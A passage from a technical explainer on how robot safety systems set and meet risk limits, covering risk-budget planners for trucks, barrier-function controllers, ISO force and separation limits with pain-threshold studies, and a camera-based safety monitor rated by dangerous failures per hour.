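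The planner keeps a running balance, which starts at ρ₀. At each step, it searches for the best plan whose total predicted risk fits within the balance. The truck carries out the first step of that plan, and the planner subtracts that step's risk from the balance and adds δ. In the racing example, the first bend would use the full 10%, so the car would have to take the second at 70 mph. Getting round the first bend safely does not restore the balance, because the limit applies to the whole race as assessed at the start.

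Each deduction covers the chance of a collision at the next step and the chance of a collision during an emergency stop that begins there. The truck may need that stop because the next observation could leave it with no plan whose risk fits within the remaining balance. The planner has already deducted the risk of braking, so the stop cannot push the total over the limit. The planner deducts the risk of a possible stop at every step, although most steps never lead to one, so the deductions tend to overstate the risk that the truck has taken.

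The reserved stop also lets the truck drive less cautiously. It can approach a junction before the other vehicle's direction is clear, because enough of the budget remains for it to brake once the direction becomes clear. The planner can use the optimistic shortcut for later steps without losing the guarantee, because it recalculates each step's risk without the shortcut before the truck carries out that step.

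The guarantee depends on a narrow definition of a collision. A stationary truck counts as safe even if another vehicle drives into it, a convention called passive safety. This is reasonable in a yard full of alert drivers, but less so on a fast road.

### What the simulations and the truck test found

In the first simulation, the truck shared a T-junction in a trailer yard with another vehicle turning left. The limit was a 1% chance of collision, which is far too high for real use but let the team count collisions in a manageable number of trials. They compared four planners over 1,000 trials each. The cost in the table is a score for the drive, and lower is better.

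| Planner | Collisions in 1,000 trials | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never replans | 7 | 24.68 |
| Replans with a fresh allowance each time | 1 | 24.18 |
| Replans and assumes the likeliest observations | 15 | 23.87 |
| Replans within a running risk budget | 10 | 24.02 |

The planner with a fresh allowance had only one collision, although in theory it can exceed the permitted chance of collision for the trip. The junction has only one risky moment, so the planner had no occasion to use the allowance twice, and its closed-eyes predictions kept the truck well back.

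Huang and colleagues conclude that the optimistic planner broke the limit and that their own met it, but the collision counts don't firmly establish either claim. A planner with a true collision rate of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions in about 8% of such experiments, and a planner with ten collisions could have a true rate as high as about 1.7%. The running totals of risk are better evidence, because both other replanning methods sometimes exceeded the risk budget and the risk-budget planner never did.

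In the second simulation, the truck had to turn left behind one vehicle while another approached. The approaching vehicle had a 70% chance of turning right and a 30% chance of going straight on. The permitted chance of collision was a more realistic one in a million. Huang and colleagues equate this limit to roughly one collision per year of operation, which they say is similar to the record of human drivers in trailer yards. If each turn takes 25 seconds, a million turns take about 290 days of non-stop driving, so the conversion is about right.

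No planner had a collision in 1,000 trials, but one that exceeded the risk limit a hundredfold would still have had about a 90% chance of completing them all without a collision. The simulation does show that the accounting improved efficiency, with the risk-budget planner's cost 9.6% lower than that of the planner with a fresh allowance. In the first simulation, the difference was less than 1%.

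The team then installed the planner on a real 12-tonne tractor-trailer, which had to turn right into an aisle while an oncoming truck either went straight on or turned left. For safety, the oncoming truck and all other obstacles existed only in software. The planner set the tractor-trailer's speed along a fixed path and replanned 20 times a second. The tractor-trailer completed the manoeuvre within its risk budget, with most of the risk at the turning point. This shows the method runs fast enough on a real vehicle and copes with imperfect steering and braking. It can't show how often the vehicle would hit something, because the risk counted against the budget was the planner's own estimate.

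The limit in this test started at one in 100,000 and rose by one in a million at every step. If each replanning counts as a step, the limit rises by about 7 percentage points per hour of driving. If a step lasts one second, as in the simulations, it rises by about 0.4 points per hour. Anyone comparing the limit with a human driver's record would need to know which kind of step applies.

### Setting the tolerated risk for an arm near a person

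For robot arms, researchers have mostly applied the limit to each moment instead of a whole trip. A common tool is the control barrier function, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For an arm near somebody's hand, it could be the distance between them minus a required clearance. At each step, the controller permits only movements that keep the number at or above a set fraction of its current value. If the fraction is 0.8 and the arm has 50 cm to spare, the next step may reduce this to 40 cm and the one after that to 32 cm. The arm therefore slows down as it approaches the hand and never comes closer than the required clearance.

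This works only if the controller knows where the hand is. Sharma and Sivaranjani (2023), in *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, two researchers at Purdue University, allow for uncertainty by turning the rule into a chance constraint. The user chooses the largest acceptable chance, ε, of breaking the rule at any one step. The controller then draws many possible positions for the obstacle and chooses the best movement that satisfies the rule for all of them. The number of positions it needs is

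N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/q) + 2m + (2m/ε) ln(2/ε)

where m is the number of quantities the controller can adjust and q is the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a movement riskier than ε. (The paper prints ln(1/q) in the last term as well, but its sample counts match the version given here.) With two quantities to adjust and q at 1%, a 10% risk needs 216 samples, 5% needs 484, 1% needs 3,045 and 0.1% needs 39,618. Making the limit a hundred times stricter therefore takes about 183 times as many samples, and the controller has to draw them afresh at every step.

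Sharma and Sivaranjani tested the method on a simulated quadcopter flying around an obstacle, with no people involved. At a tolerated risk of 0.1%, the quadcopter took a roundabout route and needed much longer to reach its goal. At higher tolerated risks, it flew more directly but sometimes entered the safety margin. They considered 5% the best compromise.

The quadcopter takes ten steps a second, so with a 5% risk limit per step, the sum of the limits reaches 100% after two seconds of flight and no longer guarantees anything. Even at 0.1% per step, the limit for a ten-second flight would be 10%. Breaking the rule doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, since the quadcopter may approach the margin too fast and then recover.

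*Safe Human–Robot Collaboration With Risk Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Sharma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, working with a person whose position was uncertain. The paper tested the method in simulation and on the real arm, and measured how the tolerated risk affected how long the task took. The user again sets the risk, and so decides how to balance safety against speed, while the controller chooses the individual movements.

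A stricter limit doesn't always make a robot less effective. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) simulates an arm that pushes an object into a partly filled slot without knowing the slot's exact position. The controller limits the CVaR of the safety margin, so it accounts for how badly the worst cases go wrong as well as how often. With a strict setting, the arm succeeded in 82% of attempts and had no contact violations. It succeeded in 55% with a setting that mostly ignored rare bad outcomes, and in 50% with a chance-constrained controller that relied on a single best estimate of the slot's position. In this task, hitting the side of the slot is both the hazard and a common way to fail, so avoiding it improves both safety and performance. A stricter limit doesn't improve performance in this way when an arm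 must wait for a person to move aside.

Enwerem and colleagues also use the union bound to extend their guarantee over repeated replanning, and the guarantee stops being useful just as quickly. If each plan has a 5% chance of breaching the margin, the bound reaches 100% after 20 plans. The proof does not cover the controller they ran, which they say only approximates the exact problem because it tests a finite number of movements and penalises excess risk instead of forbidding it.

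### Margins that change with the situation

A fixed margin has to be wide enough for the least predictable people, so it restricts the robot more than necessary around everyone else. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) lets the margin vary. It also uses a control barrier function, but with a simulated mobile robot among pedestrians instead of an arm.

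Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to limit the average size of a loss as well as the chance of missing the right answer. To collect calibration data, the team simulated encounters between the robot and people. At each step, they compared the barrier value the robot predicted with the value it would have calculated from the person's actual movement. The loss is the amount by which this error exceeds the margin. They chose the smallest margin that kept the average loss below 0.01, then trained a small neural network to predict a suitable margin from the positions of the robot and the person, the distance between them and similar information.

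They tested this in a corridor, where a person approached head-on and passed on the left or right at random, and in crowds simulated with a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians. They ran each method 100 times in the corridor and 500 times in the crowds. A violation is a breach of the safety rule, whether or not it ends in a collision, and success means the robot reached its goal in time.

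| Controller | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: violations | Crowd: success | Corridor: collisions | Corridor: violations | Corridor: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for uncertainty | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Margin that changes | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% | 2% | 15% | 78% |

In the corridor, the robot had no collisions with the fixed margin but reached its goal in time in only 14 of the 100 runs. With a changing margin, it succeeded in 78 runs and had two collisions. In the crowd, the changing margin led to fewer collisions and more successes than the fixed one, so much of the caution a fixed margin imposes evidently does not improve safety.

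Gonzales and colleagues aimed for a 99% chance of safety at each step. They acknowledge that they missed this target and attribute the miss to errors in the neural network. Even if they had met it, with an independent 1% risk at each step, 55% of the 80-step corridor runs would have included at least one violation.

The calculation by Gonzales and colleagues also contains a gap. Limiting the average loss to 0.01 ensures that the error exceeds the margin by more than 1 unit at most 1% of the time, but it could exceed the margin by smaller amounts more often. To guarantee 99% safety, the controller must add 1 unit to the margin. In these experiments, that would increase the required distance between a stationary robot and a stationary person from 1 m to at least 1.41 m. Gonzales and colleagues instead give the permitted chance of failure as 0.99, which adds only about 0.01 to the margin and,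 according to their theorem, guarantees safety just 1% of the time. This may be a slip in notation, but the collision counts are better evidence about this robot than the stated guarantee.

### When the forecast is wrong

All these sums depend on a forecast of what other people will do, and small errors in it can have large effects. In the hospital example, suppose the standard deviation of the position error is 0.15 m instead of 0.1 m. If the margins stay the same, the risk at the parked bed rises from 0.91% to 5.8%, and the combined risk of the nine open steps rises from 0.09% to 5.9%. The upper limit on the risk for the whole trip is then nearly 12% instead of 1%. With the equal split it would be almost 20%. The error would not show up in the planner's balance, because the planner calculates each deduction from the same mistaken figure.

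The stricter the limit, the more rare behaviour matters. Huang and colleagues fitted their models of other vehicles to a small set of turns that people drove for the purpose. Data like this can show how drivers usually turn, but can hardly establish what happens once in a million turns. If an oncoming driver's chance of going straight on is 60% rather than the modelled 30%, and all the danger comes from that case, the true risk is double the calculated one. The calculated risk also leaves out any behaviour that isn't in the model, such as a driver reversing out of the junction.

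The simulations couldn't expose errors of this kind. In the first one, the team drew the other vehicle's movements from the same model that the planner used to predict them. This is a fair way to test whether the planner stays within the limit when its forecast is right. The paper assumes that somebody has validated the forecasts separately.

Huang and colleagues also assume that other vehicles don't react to the truck. Real drivers slow down, wave each other through or pull out because they expect the other vehicle to stop. The planner therefore overestimates the risk and wastes time if drivers tend to give way, but underestimates the risk if they rely on the truck to give way. Gonzales and colleagues have the same problem because their pedestrian recordings contain no robots, and therefore no reactions to one. They warn that their guarantee fails if people behave differently from those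 in the training data.

A robot could instead learn the risk from its own experience. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) simulates a warehouse robot that estimates the chance of contact in each place from what has happened there. The robot can drive through an area where people pick goods, with a 14% chance of contact, or take a longer route around it. After a run that ends in contact, the algorithm gives more weight to avoiding risk, and after a run without contact it gives slightly less. If the permitted chance of contact is 1%, one contact raises the weight about 99 times as much as one run without contact lowers it.

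The robot kept its contact rate within budgets that differed by a factor of 100. But it meets the budget only on average over many runs, so a particular run may be riskier. The method also needs contacts to learn from. It made 17 times fewer contacts during training than a simpler planner, but during training in a real warehouse, each one would be a robot running into a person.

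## A factory arm limited by contact force and distance

The planners for trucks and mobile robots limit the chance of a collision, and most of them don't distinguish a brush against a sleeve from a broken wrist. Engineers who install robot arms in factories mainly use physical limits instead. They either keep the arm far enough from people that it can stop in time, or let it touch people but limit how hard it hits or presses. The rules are in ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for its installation, and it incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

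Suppose a manufacturer wants an arm to fetch steel brackets from a tray and hold each one against a housing while a worker drives in the screws. The arm could hit the worker's hand on its way, or trap the hand between the bracket and the housing.

### Assessing the whole job

Part 1 of the standard treats the bare arm as partly completed machinery. It becomes a complete machine when an integrator, the company that installs it, adds a gripper, a program and the surrounding equipment. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics*, applies to this complete "application", which includes the workpieces. Its introduction compares an arm handling a small hot metal bolt with one handling a large box of paper tissues. The bolt is more dangerous even though it is smaller, and the arm's data sheet would not show this.

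*Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2026 review of safety constraints, explains that manufacturers design collaborative robots with few sharp edges and protrusions, which keeps the pressure of a collision low. When a smooth arm holds a steel bracket, the bracket's edge can raise that pressure again.

The integrator therefore begins with a risk assessment of the task. For each place where a moving part could touch the worker, the integrator identifies the body part at risk and whether it could move away. A blow to a hand in open space is a transient contact because the hand can recoil, while a hand trapped against the housing is in quasi-static contact. Clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, so the housing deserves more attention than the open space.

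Part 2 applies only to workplaces where the operators are working adults and the public has no general access. It excludes medical, service and household robots, so the kitchen robot that hands over knives would need different rules.

The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes. Class 1 is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and Class 2 is for all others. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that under the old rules, safety-related controls had to reach performance level d on a reliability scale from a to e, however small the robot was. Level b is now usually enough for Class 1. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) adds that the classes come with their own test methods.

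Part 2 now lists a default level for each safety function, such as c for an emergency stop and d for the function that limits an arm to a reduced speed of 250 mm/s. An integrator can use a different level only after a more comprehensive risk assessment. The class describes only the arm, so even a Class 1 arm needs a new assessment once it holds a sharp bracket.

### Three ways of sharing control

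Part 2 covers three forms of collaboration, which differ in who controls the arm's movement. In hand guiding, the worker moves the arm directly. This suits the final alignment of a bracket, but it requires the worker's full attention throughout the movement.

With speed and separation monitoring, the arm follows its program, and the worker's position determines its maximum speed. The arm slows or stops when someone walks towards it. The software makes the change, so this is a simple case of system initiative. The worker doesn't need to press a button, but the arm loses time whenever anyone is nearby, including people who are only passing.

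Power and force limiting lets the arm keep moving beside the worker, and even touch them, as long as the contact stays within limits on force and pressure. Nobody has to take over or give way. But the arm moves slowly wherever contact is possible, and the worker has to tolerate an occasional bump.

ISO/TS 15066 had a fourth mode, in which the robot stood still under monitoring while a person was in the shared space. Part 2 now lists monitored standstill among its general safety functions. An integrator can also combine modes. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes earlier systems that switch between limiting force and monitoring separation depending on the person's distance. The bracket arm could move quickly between the tray and the housing while the worker is out of reach, then limit its force once the worker steps up to the housing.

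### How far away the worker has to be

For speed and separation monitoring, the integrator calculates a protective separation distance. If the worker comes closer than this, the arm must begin to stop. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 s to stop.

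| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The worker's movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | The arm's movement before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The arm's movement while it brakes | 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C, Z_d, Z_r | Reach beyond the point of detection, and errors in the positions of worker and arm | assumed | 0.15 m |
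| S | Protective separation distance | | 1.04 m |

The braking distance calculation assumes that the arm slows at a constant rate, so its average speed is half its starting speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* makes the same assumption. It puts the error in the robot's position at about 0.1 mm, which is negligible, so nearly all of the allowance is for uncertainty about the person.

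The worker's walking accounts for more than 60% of the distance. Each additional 0.1 s of reaction time adds 26 cm because both the worker and the arm keep moving. A slow camera can therefore add more distance than a slow brake. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes at the same rate, the distance falls to about 0.64 m.

The calculation also depends on the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 2.5 m/s who triggers the stop at 1.04 m would reach the arm while it was still moving at about 0.27 m/s, even if the sensors made no error.

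A worker driving screws into the housing stands much less than a metre from the arm, so an arm that relied on distance alone would be stopped for most of the job. To hold the bracket while the worker fastens it, the arm has to be allowed to touch the worker.

### How fast the arm may hit a hand

The speed limit for contact comes from a simple model of a collision, in which the flesh behaves like a spring. When the arm hits a hand, the energy of their relative motion goes into compressing the spring, and the force is greatest when the spring is fully compressed. If v is the speed at which they approach each other, k the stiffness of the flesh and F the greatest permitted force, then

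½μv² = F² / 2k, which gives v = F / √(μk)

The quantity μ combines the mass of the hand, m_H, with the effective mass of the arm, m_R:

μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Suppose the hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the arm has an effective mass of 10 kg, and the force limit is 280 N. Then μ is 0.566 kg, √(μk) is 206 kg/s, and the hand and arm may approach each other at up to 280/206, or about 1.4 m/s. If the hand is moving towards the arm at 1 m/s, the arm may move towards the hand at only about 0.4 m/s.

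Doubling the arm's effective mass to 20 kg hardly changes the result, because a hand that light bounces away. The arm's mass matters much more if the housing is behind the hand, because the hand can't recoil and the full 10 kg replaces μ in the formula. The permitted force is also lower, because people tolerate a brief impact better than pinching. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* puts the pain threshold for impacts at about twice the one for pinching. With a limit of 140 N, the permitted speed drops to 0.16 m/s. The flesh would compress by less than 2 mm before the force reached the limit, so the arm must also detect the contact and stop pushing almost immediately.

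The effective mass of the arm is an approximation. The final draft of Part 2 from 2024 took it as half the robot's total mass, so the 10 kg here would represent a 20 kg arm. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, this simple method lets heavy robots exceed the force limits and works only for blunt shapes, so it can't guarantee safety for every collaborative robot. Other researchers use a more precise method that calculates the arm's effective mass at the point of contact, but it assumes that the person is standing still and that the engineer knows the person's pose and the critical point of contact.

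Pressure has a separate limit. As IBF Solutions explains, force limits usually matter for broad contacts with the arm or its padding, and pressure limits for edges on tools and workpieces. With limits of 280 N and 280 N/cm², the pressure limit is stricter whenever the force acts on less than 1 cm². If the edge of the bracket touches the hand over 0.6 cm², the permitted force is 168 N and the permitted speed falls from 1.4 to 0.8 m/s. These figures assume even pressure, but an edge concentrates it, so the real limits would be lower. Rounding the edge or covering it with foam may therefore raise the permitted speed more than buying a lighter arm would.

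These limits can lengthen the work cycle considerably. Integrators typically set one constant speed that is safe for the worst collision possible at the workstation, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes. If the bracket arm travels 0.8 m to the housing, the trip takes about 0.6 s at 1.4 m/s and 5 s at 0.16 m/s, ignoring acceleration. Most of the added time comes from applying the clamping limit to the first 70 cm, where the arm can't trap a hand. If the arm slows down only for the last 10 cm, where it could, the trip takes about 1.1 s.

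### The volunteers behind the limits

All of these calculations need a limit on how much force a body part can take. ISO/TS 15066 gave limits for 29 places on the body, intended to keep any contact from going beyond the onset of pain. Some of the pressure limits came from a study of 100 volunteers by Melia and colleagues, while the force limits were estimated from earlier literature. The specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), included a note that its values would probably change.

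Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, set out to replace the estimates with measurements. They tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. For pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a block against the skin at 1 mm per second until the volunteer pressed a switch to signal slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same place repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before the blow.

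The team used an aluminium block 14 mm square with rounded edges for what they call semi-sharp contact, and a foam disc 30 mm across for blunt contact. The table gives some of the limits they propose.

| Place on the body | Pinching: pressure (N/cm²) | Pinching: force (N) | Impact: pressure (N/cm²) | Impact: force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 40 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Breastbone | 50 | 80 | 80 | 110 |
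| Forearm muscle | 50 | 100 | 140 | 170 |
| Palm | 60 | 150 | 280 | 330 |
| Back of the hand | 170 | 150 | 470 | 250 |
| Thigh muscle | 70 | 140 | 160 | 200 |

The permitted impact force for the palm is nearly five times that for the jaw. An arm that moves slowly enough to meet the limit for hands may therefore be much too fast when a worker bends down to look at a screw.

Each of these figures is the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, adjusted for a workforce that is 70% male. A contact exactly at the limit would therefore cause at least slight pain in three-quarters of that workforce. Behrens and colleagues chose this percentile because ISO/TS 15066 used it for its semi-sharp pinching limits. Their fitted model implies that a blunt impact of 280 N would hurt about 60% of such a workforce on the palm and about 80% on the back of the hand.

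The mix of men and women also matters. At the proposed limit for a blunt impact on the breastbone, the same model implies that about nine in ten women and about six in ten men would feel pain. These figures are rough because only ten women and ten men took that test.

The pressure limits for pinching have an even smaller basis, since they all come from a control group of 11 people. For the pad of the forefinger, the model gives 78 N/cm², but the 95% confidence interval runs from 43 to 155. An integrator deciding how hard the edge of a bracket may press on a trapped finger is relying on one of the least certain numbers in the study.

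Behrens and colleagues used the same group to check the pressure thresholds that Melia and colleagues had measured with an identical test block. The older thresholds were on average almost three times as high as the new ones, and nearly seven times as high for the abdomen (335 N/cm² against 49). Behrens and colleagues argue that the older abdominal figure can't be right, because it implies a force about ten times the one Melia's team reported. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, volunteers also began to feel pain below the ISO/TS 15066 limits. Results from two separate groups of volunteers therefore suggest that some of the limits permit more pain than ISO intended.

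More pain does not necessarily mean injury. None of the 112 volunteers was injured, and the few existing studies of bruising and swelling suggest that these begin at about three times the force at which pain does. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, people who continued to the greatest pain they could bear reached it above the ISO limits, and very few of them had minor bruises afterwards. Behrens and colleagues ask whether limits based on the onset of pain are too conservative, because they expect such limits to make robots slow. They would like standards committees to consider limits based on slight injury as well. But they say only one pilot study had looked at the onset of injury in several people, which is little evidence for setting a higher limit.

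The results apply most directly to the places on the body that the researchers tested. Pain thresholds can vary widely even within a small area of skin, so a limit for one spot on the forearm may not hold a few centimetres away. The volunteers were of working age, and doctors excluded anyone whose health might have caused complications or distorted the results. The doctors also ruled out tests on the neck muscle, because a blow there could harm important nerves. The limit for the neck is therefore 1.2 times the limit for the temple, a ratio taken from Melia's data.

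The 2025 edition makes the requirement to limit force and pressure a binding part of the standard, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains. The table of pain thresholds, however, is in an annex that ISO labels informative, meaning that it is guidance, while the annex on separation distance is normative, or binding. This distinction seems reasonable, since an engineer can measure how long an arm takes to stop far more reliably than anyone can predict when a particular person will feel pain.

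### Testing the finished cell

Before the manufacturer accepts the arm, the integrator must check that the installed cell (the arm and everything around it) stays within the limits. Part 2 has a clause on verifying the biomechanical limits and an annex of guidance on validating applications that limit power and force. An engineer tests the bracket arm by running its real program against a measuring device, with a bracket in the gripper. The device needs a spring about as stiff as a hand, with a force sensor behind it and a pressure-sensitive film on the front.

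The sensor must be fast, because an impact lasts only a few hundredths of a second or less. Behrens and colleagues recorded force 10,000 times a second in their impact tests, but only 100 times a second when they pinched people slowly. Pressure is harder to measure. Their film did not cover the whole face of the aluminium block, including its rounded corners, so they estimated the missing values from nearby readings. They started a computer simulation to check the estimates but ran out of money. An engineer testing a bracket has the same difficulty at its edge, where the pressure is likely to be highest.

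A device bolted to the table also behaves like a trapped hand. In the collision model, an arm that would hit a free hand with 280 N would hit a fixed device of the same stiffness with nearly 1,200 N. The engineer has to correct the reading for a free contact or let the device recoil as a hand would. Otherwise, the engineer would have to slow the arm to about a quarter of the speed that the limit allows.

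Even an accurate test covers only the contacts someone thought to measure. Measurements taken at hand height don't apply to the worker's face, and any change to the bracket, the gripper or the program requires a new measurement. The test also assumes that the arm stays within its speed limit. If a controller fault lets it move twice as fast, the model predicts twice the force, so the reliability of the safety functions needs its own limit.

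### How hard and how often

The exposure unit for a force limit is a single contact. The limit caps the severity of each contact but not the number of contacts, so an arm that bumps a worker's hand at 280 N once a year and one that does so 20 times a shift would both pass. A limit on the chance of collision would distinguish the two arms, but it doesn't account for severity.

The initial risk assessment can take into account how often contact occurs, and an integrator who expected 20 bumps a shift would presumably redesign the job. But this is a matter of judgement, and the force measurement would not reveal a mistake in it.

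Marvel, Falco and Marstio tried to bring the two together in *Characterizing Task-Based Human-Robot Collaboration Safety in Manufacturing* (2015). Their method assesses the risk of a whole task while the robot system is still being designed. It accounts for the tools, the type and duration of expected contacts, and the force and pressure on the worker over the course of the task. A series of light contacts can therefore add to the assessed risk, even if each would be acceptable by itself.

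The pain data make a rough version of this possible. Suppose the bracket arm is likely to hit the worker's palm twice a shift. At 280 N, each contact has about a 60% chance of causing pain, so the worker can expect a little over one painful contact per shift. If the integrator slows the arm so that the force is 150 N, the chance falls to about 11%, or one painful contact every four or five shifts. Moving the tray so that the arm rarely crosses the worker's reach might achieve as much without slowing the arm, but it would not help the integrator comply with a rule that limits only force.

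The number of contacts is hard to predict. An engineer can measure force during a test, but how often a worker will reach into the arm's path depends on habits the worker hasn't yet formed when the designers make their assessment. Marvel and colleagues offer their example tasks as illustrations, so the examples can't show whether designers predict contacts accurately. A manufacturer could check by recording every contact during the first months of work and repeating the calculation with the real count.

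## A camera safety system with a limit on dangerous failures per hour

Because force and distance limits depend on working sensors and controls, engineers also limit how often this equipment may fail per hour. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) calculate such a limit for a system that uses cameras and neural networks. The networks locate a person and predict the person's position over the next 0.4 seconds. A runtime monitor then stops the robot arm before it can reach the person.

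### Performance levels

A safety function is a single protective task, such as stopping the arm when somebody comes close, and it covers everything from the sensor to the brake. PFH_D is the average probability per hour that a safety function fails dangerously. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, divides PFH_D values into five performance levels. Its 2023 edition calls PFH_D an average frequency and shortens it to PFH, but DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) describes this as a change of name only. The ranges in the table come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column applies them to 10,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year.

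| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Dangerous failures per year, 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 2 to 20 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 20 to 60 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 60 to 200 |
| a | 10 to 100 | 200 to 2,000 |

Level d is common for collaborative robots. A robot with the highest failure rate that level allows would fail dangerously about once in 500 years, so 10,000 of them would have about 20 dangerous failures a year between them. Whether a failure injures anyone depends on who is within reach.

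IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, explains that the level a machine needs is usually based on how serious an injury could be, how much time people spend in the danger zone and whether they could get out of the way. Exposure counts as short only if people enter at most once every 15 minutes and are there for no more than a twentieth of the operating time. If a worker could hardly avoid a serious injury, the machine needs level d for short exposure and level e for longer exposure.

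### A stop that is always ready

The monitor is SARA shield, which a team at the Technical University of Munich describes in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of the arm's planned movement and adds a complete stop, which might take 0.3 seconds. It calculates the regions the arm and the person could each occupy during that time. If the regions don't overlap, the arm makes the short movement. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the shield approved in an earlier cycle.

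The arm starts at a standstill and never moves without an approved stop to follow, so by induction it always has a safe way to stop. The truck planner of Huang and colleagues also kept an emergency stop in reserve, but it allowed a small calculated risk of collision during the stop. The shield allows no such risk, provided that the person is inside the region it has calculated.

In the original version, a motion-tracking system measured the person's position, and the shield assumed that any part of the body could move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues report that *SaRA*, the software tool that does this calculation, takes a few microseconds to predict where one person could be. But the prediction is very cautious, because it allows for a hand being anywhere within about half a metre of its measured position by the time the robot arm in the example has stopped.

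The shield can also permit contact, allowing an overlap if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough for the body part concerned. The limit is stricter wherever the arm could trap someone. The shield rules out trapping if, for example, the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or the arm is moving away from the table. The camera experiments used the simpler rule of keeping the arm and the person apart.

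The proof also requires a known maximum error in the person's measured position. Motion tracking can provide one, but it usually requires the person to wear markers, which is impractical in most workplaces. A neural network has no such maximum, since it occasionally places an elbow far from its true position. Thumm and colleagues therefore replace the fixed maximum with a region that contains the person with a measured probability.

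### From images to error spheres

A network called YOLO26 finds 13 joints, such as wrists and knees, in each camera image and estimates how uncertain each position is. In the main tests, the system combined the views of two cameras to place the joints in three dimensions. Another network uses the last two seconds of movement, recorded as 50 poses, to predict the next ten poses at 40-millisecond intervals. It also estimates the uncertainty of each predicted position.

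The predictions are less accurate than those of the best earlier model in the comparison, with an average error of 69 mm at 0.4 seconds against 57 mm. Thumm and colleagues think this is probably because their network predicts 13 joints while the others predict 22. For safety, however, accuracy matters less than having a reliable estimate of how large the errors can be.

To find out, they use conformal calibration, as the sorting robot did, but on distances instead of answers. They divide each error in the calibration set by the network's estimate of the spread in the least certain direction. For each joint and each future time, they take the value that 99.99% of these ratios do not exceed. While running, the system multiplies this value by the current estimate of the spread to get the radius of a sphere around the predicted position. If the value for a wrist is 9 and the network estimates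 a spread of 3 cm, the radius is 27 cm. If the wrist becomes easier to predict and the estimated spread falls to 1 cm, the radius shrinks to 9 cm.

Each prediction therefore produces 130 spheres, one for each of 13 joints at each of ten points in time. Between those points, the system enlarges the spheres at 2 m/s, the body speed in the newer edition of the standard on approach speeds. It then joins the spheres of neighbouring joints into rounded cylinders, adds the thickness of the limb and sends the result to the shield.

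Thumm and colleagues tested the system on Human3.6M, a public collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. They compared it with three alternatives. The first applies the 2 m/s limit in every direction from a calibrated estimate of the current pose. The second uses the largest calibrated value for every joint and time. The third skips calibration and assumes the errors are normally distributed with the spread the network estimates. The last column of the table gives the upper limit on PFH_D, at 99.999% confidence.

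| Method | Positions missed per 100,000 | Median volume of a region | Limit per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 2 m/s in every direction | 0.5 | 0.686 m³ | 0.16 |
| Largest calibrated value throughout | 0.1 | 0.413 m³ | 0.019 |
| Separate value for each joint and time | 16 | 0.090 m³ | 0.95 |
| No calibration | 680 | 0.011 m³ | 16,100 |

Using separate values gives regions with a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the speed limit. If the regions are spheres, this reduces the radius from about 55 to 28 cm, so the arm can work roughly 27 cm closer to the person before it has to stop. The smaller regions make the limit on dangerous failures about six times higher, but it is still just inside level d. Using the largest value throughout gives a limit in the range for level e. The regions are then usually smaller than those from the speed limit, but about twice as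 large in the least certain 5% of cases.

Without calibration, the limit corresponds to one dangerous failure every 62 hours. The network's uncertainty estimates greatly understate the chance of rare errors, which are the errors that matter here.

### When the input looks unfamiliar

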